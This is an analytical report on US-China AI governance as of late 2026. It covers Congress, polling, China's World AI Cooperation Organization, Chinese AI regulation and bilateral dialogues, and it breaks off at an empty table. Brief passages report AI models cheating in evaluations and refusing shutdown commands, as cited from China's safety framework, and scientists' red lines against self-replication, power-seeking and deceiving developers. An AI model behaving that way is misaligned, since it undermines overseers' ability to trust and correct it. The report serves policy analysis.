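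Agreements that rest on the president alone are the most fragile. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement on his own authority, Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for an American statute as well as the president's signature. Even so, leaving a treaty usually requires notice, which gives the other parties time to respond.

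### What can the new Congress change?

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

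One clause of Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to the sponsors' announcement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The domestic half of the bill specifies who must obey, who would check and what the penalty would be, while the international half only sets a goal. It would not create any duty to another state, and a president who disliked the goal could negotiate slowly or badly. Still, a domestic ban would give American negotiators something to offer, because they could ask China to match a limit the United States had already accepted.

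The bill faced long odds in the Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both houses, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both on 3 November. The next day, the Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that they and their allies had 54 Senate seats, with two races uncalled, and a clear majority in the House.

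From January Democrats can hold hearings, question nominees, block legislation and attach conditions to bills that the president needs. Domestic safety laws have become more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. But the Sanders-Casar bill lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It came from the party's progressive wing, and other Democrats may prefer something milder.

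Until 2029, an international agreement depends mostly on Trump. The new majorities in Congress cannot negotiate with China themselves. A treaty needs 67 senators, so even if they win both uncalled seats, they would need at least 11 Republican votes. An ordinary bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house.

His views may be less fixed than his speeches suggest. He rejected "globalist regulation" at the APEC meeting in November, but the same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulation for safety and would work on it together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He did not describe any particular rule.

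The election might make an agreement with Beijing harder. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress met. Legislators are also negotiating over tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would restrict China's purchases but not the AI models American companies can train.

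### What have Americans been asked?

The American public seems more worried about AI than the president is. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

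These views concern pace and what the American government should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, also covered company conduct, and 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. On pace, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful systems until someone could assess their safety, 47% wanted to slow it down, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported these figures and also that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

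Support for slowing AI development weakens when people consider falling behind. On 17 September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps lose ground to other countries. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The finding came from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

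None of these results measures support for an international agreement. Some people who want a slowdown might prefer American laws and distrust any promise from Beijing. Some who oppose a unilateral slowdown might accept a limit that also applied to China, if they believed inspectors could catch cheating. To find out, a pollster would have to ask about a specific bargain, including whether respondents would let foreign inspectors into American data centres in return for access to Chinese ones.

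## What does China offer other countries?

China has offered other countries help in using AI and a larger say in how the world governs it. It made the offer in four documents between 2023 and 2025, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation in Shanghai to carry it out. Most of the offer is capacity-building, such as training, computing power, open models and infrastructure. China can provide all of this without accepting any limits on what its own laboratories build.

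### Four documents in two years

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. The Chinese government argued in it that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It called on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, and on governments to discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework. It also objected to exclusive groups and trade restrictions that hold other countries back, plainly a complaint about American limits on chip sales.

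In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building, without a vote and with American support. It encourages help for developing countries but does not require anyone to give it. The resolution also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China can cite that phrase when objecting to export controls, although the United States evidently did not read it as a commitment to sell chips.

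In New York that September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an action plan for capacity-building. It covered infrastructure, uses of AI in industry, training, data and safety, and mostly set directions for cooperation.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang warned the conference of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, found detailed safety proposals in the plan but thought it unclear how China would carry them out. Its *Special Edition* on the conference also called the proposed organisation's details and timetable vague. Xi repeated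 the proposal later that year, but the details were still sparse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. None had formally announced beforehand that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The turnout may have disappointed the organisers. A Kazakh government document from shortly before the ceremony referred to up to 50 participating states, according to Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

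Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37 members. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, and WAICO is the organisation's acronym.) Sixteen, including Russia, are in Asia, thirteen are in Africa, five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three are in Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China and Russia account for much of both. No member of the G7 or the EU joined. India, Nigeria, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are also missing from the list, so the organisation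 cannot claim to represent the whole developing world.

The agreement sets up a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

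These summaries of the agreement mention no limit on AI development, no inspectors and no penalties. Members presumably take on some duties, since a treaty that founds an organisation usually requires at least cooperation and often a financial contribution. In August 2026, however, little was known about how this organisation would work or who would pay for it, as Veronika Blablová pointed out in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies.

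The organisation was still being set up in November. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported. The Russian government then accepted the agreement.

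It is unclear whether the treaty has taken effect. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) dates the agreement to 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. Members have at least begun to meet. Iranian officials attended a gathering in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* described as the organisation's first summit.

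### What has China delivered?

Xi made his most concrete promises at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. He said China would provide 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and set up cooperation centres with the African Union and with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He also promised an AI system for weather warnings.

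Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. If China divided those 1,000 equally among the more than 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would hardly close the gap between countries.

No public count yet shows how many people have taken up these places. The promise was only four months old in November, so the lack of a count is not a sign of failure, but the Foreign Ministry was still describing practical cooperation as something to come. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) reports that several member institutions of the Global AI Capacity Development Network joined a discussion at the Shanghai conference, but their attendance does not show how many people the network has trained.

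Blablová thought the new organisation looked mostly like a way to group work that China was already doing with individual countries. If she is right, some help is reaching recipients, but it will be hard to tell new projects from old ones under a new name.

Computing power may be the hardest part of the offer to deliver, and Xi's reported promises include no figure for it. China is itself short of advanced chips. Practitioners at the conference described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they use through partners abroad. China could still build data centres in other countries for less demanding uses, but it probably has little top-end capacity to spare.

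Open models are the part of China's offer that is clearly already available. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights (trained parameters) of capable models, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. These models are cheap and permissively licensed, and are probably more useful than a seminar to a government or start-up with little money. CEIAS describes them as increasingly widespread abroad.

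But companies release these models, and the Chinese state has not committed to ensuring that the releases continue. Graylin and colleagues judge that this openness has more to do with commercial considerations than political ones. Laboratory leaders told them they had felt no official pressure to stop releasing models openly, although Reuters and the Financial Times had reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models.

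### What does China want in return?

As it did in 2023, China publicly asks for a central role for the UN, respect for sovereignty, equal access to technology, and an end to chip restrictions and exclusive groups. On 17 July 2026 Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interpreted as a rebuke to American policy. He also criticised export restrictions on advanced semiconductors, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026).

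In private conversations at the conference, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese contacts most often wanted the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They also hoped to use the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Countries that accept Chinese training cannot grant either request, but they can support China's position at the UN. Blablová expects the organisation to give China a standing group of supporters there.

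The request for a central UN role is in tension with the new organisation's position outside the UN system, which Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. Chinese officials answer that one of the organisation's purposes is to support the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres seemed content with this. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

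Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, told CEIAS that China supports the parts of the UN system where governments decide, and is less supportive of forums that give companies and civil society a role. He thinks that in practice "sovereignty" means deference to state control of information. American officials also promise buyers "real AI sovereignty", and both countries, as suppliers, explain what sovereignty requires.

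### Do developing countries want what China offers?

There is good evidence, some of it from outside China, that developing countries want this kind of help. Governments and other groups sent more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to cover skills, data and affordable computing power, much the same list as China's.

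Chinese commentators present the organisation as an answer to this demand. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argued that AI governance was fragmented and that developing countries were seriously under-represented in it. The complaint is reasonable, and Guterres made a similar one in Shanghai when he warned against leaving AI to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

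Members give more specific reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that states now compete for talent, computing power, data and a role in writing international rules, according to Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Kazakhstan already has a supercomputer and plans a data-centre complex of up to one gigawatt, so it seems to want a say in the rules at least as much as basic training.

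At the Beijing meeting, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi of Iran's Foreign Ministry asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. He complained that technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" widened the gap between countries. He also wanted governments to treat the military use of AI as a serious danger, which may be difficult in an organisation that handles only civilian AI. Iran's representatives proposed an AI ethics department within the organisation. Tehran Times, citing the Mehr news agency, quoted an Iranian official as saying that some members liked the idea.

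Ministers tend to speak warmly of an organisation they have just joined, so these statements are better evidence of what members hope for than of what they will get. Signing also probably required little of them. The decisions of countries that stayed out might be more informative, but most of those countries have not explained them.

Western analysts tend to see this as a bid for influence. Caster thinks that training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards gradually shape what people accept as good practice. Members may then, in Caster's view, promote Chinese approaches in more powerful forums. The Business Times published a similar argument, that the organisation needs no formal authority to affect how countries use AI. But for now, Caster considers China's leadership "more aspirational than impactful".

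Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, puts more weight on markets. She thinks China is trying to make its open models the worldwide default, which would take customers and pricing power from American companies. She questions whether anyone in China will profit. Developers struggle to charge much for a model that everyone can download, and competition among Chinese developers has already reduced their profit margins. A strategy that depends on companies giving away their main product may not last, which should worry the recipients too.

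The United States offers other countries exports, finance and volunteers as well as imposing restrictions, and China may soon restrict its own exports. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts an open, development-minded path under Chinese leadership with an American one centred on export controls.

Demand and influence are probably both correct explanations. Graylin and colleagues roughly agree, judging that China intends to compete with Western-led institutions but that the content of its programme fits well with the UN's aims. They therefore recommend that Western governments seek observer status and take part in technical work. Recipients might do best to accept help from both sides while keeping the ability to switch. Their ability to switch will depend on details such as whether a data centre built with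 Chinese help can run other countries' models, and whether the organisation's standards match those used elsewhere.

### What do the offers oblige China to do?

The table applies the four questions to the main offers.

| Offer | Who is bound | To do what | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places | The Chinese government, politically | Provide the places within five years | No body announced, though anyone could count | Embarrassment |
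| Centres with ASEAN and the African Union | The Chinese government, politically | Set up the centres | The partner organisations, informally | Complaints from the partners |
| Open models | Nobody | Nothing specific | Nobody | Users keep the models they have but may get no new ones |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states, once the treaty is in force for them | Cooperate through the organisation | Its Council, at most | No penalty in the published summaries |

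The training promise does better on these questions than many statements about AI governance because it includes a number and a deadline, but it is not legally binding.

The founding agreement is the only one of China's offers that is a treaty. China signed it, was the first to ratify it, hosts the headquarters and, as depositary, keeps the official records of who has joined. American officials have offered no comparable treaty on AI, and Beijing deserves some credit for choosing a treaty, which is harder to abandon than a speech. But the duties seem to be about working together. The published accounts describe no requirement for China to supply a given amount of computing power, share a particular model or limit the training of its own systems.

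If Beijing restricted exports of its most capable open models, it would contradict three years of speeches about equal access. Recipient countries could protest in the Council in Shanghai, but judging by what is publicly known about the agreement, they could not accuse China of breaking it.

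## What limits on itself has China accepted?

Chinese law limits what AI companies may offer the public, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. China can change its own laws, though, and it has promised other countries much less about what its developers will build. Xi Jinping often says that AI must stay under human control, but in his main statements of 2026 he did not say what Chinese developers would have to stop doing or who would check that they had stopped.

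### What does "human control" mean?

Xi gave his fullest account in a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version, Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". At the White House in September, he told Trump that their countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to do this, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* In Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer communication and coordination for the same purpose, according to Xinhua's official readout of the meeting.

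Describing his Shenzhen meeting with Xi, Trump told NBC that they both thought some minimal limits on AI would be good but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The Chinese readout of the meeting does not mention limits.

"Human control" could describe different arrangements. One company might require an employee to approve every important action that an AI agent takes. Another might let its agents run freely but be able to switch off the data centre if something goes wrong. Both could say that a human was in control and go on training larger models.

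The Chinese word for "controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She commented on the July speech in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, and Xi's mention of "loss of control" struck her as new. He said in the closing passage of the complete Chinese text that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. Arcesati knows of no earlier time he raised this risk about AI in particular, though he had raised it in January about future technologies in general.

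She doubts that this shows a concern with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the prominence of the passage matters more. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their speeches. Lu thinks they treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and have become more interested as Chinese companies approach the frontier.

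Other officials put different dangers first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in an article for a magazine on internet policy, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He began with hostile forces using deepfakes and generated text to spread political rumours. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies over technology, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. He did not list an AI system escaping its developers' control. Chen runs an intelligence service, so his list partly reflects his job. But foreign negotiators should probably ask which risks a Chinese official has in mind when he offers to cooperate on "AI safety".

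### Has Beijing accepted a treaty or inspectors?

On 15 September 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He wanted all countries to build a global framework based on broad consensus, with the United Nations as the main channel. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as having "noted" the American industry's remarks. He did not say in either account whether Chinese companies should slow down too.

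Two weeks later another reporter asked whether the new AI dialogue with the United States meant China had moved towards the American preference for bilateral arrangements. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the dialogue an "important pathway" alongside it, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

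Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to proposing common rules on 23 October, when he said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Such rules would presumably apply in China too, but Wang named none and offered only to discuss them.

Supporting rules "within the UN framework" commits China to very little. A General Assembly resolution would not normally bind China, and China can veto any Security Council resolution that would. It could block any clause it disliked in a treaty negotiated by consensus, and could still decline to ratify the final text. Accepting a specific duty, such as a cap on training runs that foreign inspectors could check, would commit it to much more.

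In the statements quoted above, Xi, Wang and Guo do not accept a treaty limit on frontier AI, outside inspection or a cap on computing power. Nor do they name a red line, meaning a capability or behaviour that no AI system may have. Other Chinese officials may have gone further. In July 2023, for instance, China's ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments, which sounds like the beginning of a red line, though he did not say who would decide that such a moment had come.

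The clearest limit that Xi has endorsed is his 2024 understanding with Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The understanding does not restrict civilian developers.

Foreign inspection might also clash with China's emphasis on sovereignty. On 26 October Guo called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). But China already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it has been a party to since 1997. An AI developer's code and model weights may be harder to open to foreign inspectors than a chemical plant, because an inspector could copy them.

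### The rules that bind Chinese companies

Chinese developers have had binding duties under domestic law for several years. The most important come from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The authorities can order corrections and suspend the service.

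A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers. Testers then put a sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon.

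| Rules | In effect since | Main duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Assess public services and file their algorithms |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in hidden data |
| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Protect users of AI that imitates a human companion |

The labelling measures help people recognise deepfakes. The draft of the rules on human-like services mostly covered emotional dependence and the protection of children and older people. Both address real harms, but they do little about a model that could cause a catastrophe without deceiving or upsetting its users.

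The Interim Measures also do not apply to research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without the assessment that a public chatbot needs. The Council of Europe's convention similarly excludes most unreleased research. This gap is serious for frontier AI because a system that can attack computer networks or help design its successor may be dangerous before its release.

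According to Lu, China concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes "modest requirements" on the underlying models. But Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that she expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Neither would be an international duty, but a government that already tests models for dangerous capabilities could more easily promise another government that it would stop some models.

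### What is the AI Safety Governance Framework?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese document that deals most directly with catastrophic risk, but it is not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" of principles and countermeasures, not a new hard law. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published that version in September 2024 and has revised the framework every September since. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

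Version 2.0, from 2025, added a principle about preventing loss of control, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the document as a roadmap for future standards and find growing concern in it about the abuse of open models. They single out its recommendation for a national system to assess AI safety, but caution that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

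Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". He wrote that the framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The CAC published his commentary on its website, so the regulator was at least comfortable with a researcher linking its framework to human survival.

Version 3.0 is more practical. It sorts risks into five levels and discusses models that cheated in evaluations or refused commands to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. It recommends that companies give each AI agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. An engineer could check whether a company had taken these steps, but could not check "human control" in the same way.

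Compliance would be checked inside China. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, described self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Much of this system does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), said China still needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

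The framework could lead to binding duties later, since officials expect the committee's work to shape national standards, then industry rules and finally company practice. It could also complicate negotiations, because version 3.0 classifies supply chain disruption caused by other countries' export controls as an "inherent" safety risk of AI. Chinese negotiators could use this classification to ask Washington to relax its chip controls as part of an AI safety agreement, and American negotiators would almost certainly see that as a commercial demand.

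### What have Chinese developers promised?

Chinese companies have made some voluntary commitments. Zhipu AI was among the sixteen companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The promise is fairly demanding on paper because it covers training as well as release, but each company sets its own levels.

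In December 2024 China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support frontier safety research. More of the leading Chinese developers signed these commitments than the ones made in Seoul, but these were less demanding because they set no common level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

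The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to define such levels in a risk management framework they published in July 2025. They proposed "red lines" that developers must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory trains its own models, but it cannot require DeepSeek or Alibaba to follow the framework.

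The leading companies have shown little enthusiasm in public for stopping. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effects on society and wanted technology companies to defend society. His main worry was jobs, and he did not propose a limit on training.

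Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model the same week as Xi's July speech. Schaefer noted that releasing stronger models openly carries greater risks, because no company can recall weights that others have downloaded, but Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in the speech. To limit dangerous capabilities, a government would eventually have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish, and Xi did not say how he would determine that.

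### The scientists who want red lines

Prominent Chinese scientists have said much more precisely what they would forbid. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. They also ruled out systems that substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their developers about whether they could do any of these things.

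The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. The group proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. It also suggested that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules enforced the red lines. The scientists answered all four questions about a binding duty, at least in outline, while Xi has answered hardly any of them in his statements.

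They did not sign on behalf of the Chinese government. Some are close to it. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who also signed, has chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance. Such people would probably not keep signing statements that Beijing strongly opposed. But the authorities can tolerate a scientific proposal, and even learn from it, without intending to accept it. In July 2025 another meeting in the series, in Shanghai, called for red lines that countries could verify. Xi did not propose any when he spoke in the same city a year later.

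### Open to limits, or free to praise them?

China's record has two plausible readings. Beijing might accept limits that bound both countries, but Washington has never formally offered any. Or Chinese leaders may praise global governance because they expect the United States to refuse it, which would spare them from having to accept it.

Xi's growing attention to loss of control supports the more hopeful reading, that China might accept binding limits, since he could have offered training places to developing countries without discussing it. China also has much of what it would need to enforce a limit, including a regulator that can already suspend AI services and technical standards it could extend. Wang's reference to globally applicable rules left room to negotiate rules that would also bind China. American officials have not tested whether China would agree to such rules, since they have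 mostly rejected international rules without proposing a narrower bargain.

The more sceptical reading is based on Xi's decision not to sign the September 2026 declaration, in which other leaders urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Signing would have carried little risk for him, because Trump did not sign either and China would have looked more cooperative than the United States. Xi may have been unwilling to endorse binding rules without an American commitment, or he may equally have disliked the rules. Lu welcomes the change in Beijing's rhetoric but cannot say whether it is strategic or opportunistic, or whether action will follow.

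The sceptical reading seems slightly more likely. China could make an explicitly conditional offer, such as promising to admit inspectors to its largest data centres if the United States did the same. It would have no obligation if the United States refused. Chinese officials might avoid making such an offer because it would reveal their bargaining position, or because they fear a limit that would preserve an American lead. Until China or the United States makes one, there is little evidence to show whether China is waiting for reciprocity or is glad not to receive it.

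## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

Washington and Beijing have set up a dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to American officials, they also agree that humans must take part in major military decisions. These are smaller steps than limiting frontier AI, which neither government has publicly offered to do if the other does the same. The two governments have not published a joint text, so the record consists of each government's own statements and, for the most recent meeting, mostly of what Americans told reporters afterwards.

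### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the form and content of the talks were unclear. The White House said the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics.

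American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while several ministries supported the Chinese team. It argues that Washington treated the talks as a way to manage risks from the technology, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. There was no second round under Biden.

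The two leaders went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The two governments reported this in nearly the same words in separate accounts of the meeting, but neither account created a legal duty.

The nuclear understanding covers very little. AI could still help to detect an incoming missile or rank the possible responses, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might rely on it heavily. Neither government gave up much by agreeing. The United States had already adopted the principle as its own policy in 2022, and the Chinese leadership has no obvious reason to let software make a decision it guards so closely. The understanding was still worth having, because each government had now stated the principle directly to the other.

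Talks resumed under Donald Trump. He and Xi agreed on a government dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's forum on the visit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, referred in its introduction to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

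So the subject has moved from security officials and diplomats to trade negotiators. This may help the dialogue survive, since both governments want to keep the trade truce and their trade teams meet often. But it also makes AI safety part of the same negotiations as chips and soybeans, where either side could withhold cooperation on it to win concessions on trade.

### Two texts from one summit

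Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. On the second day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "That is China's position also," according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Tulsa Today reprinted its main points in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

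| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
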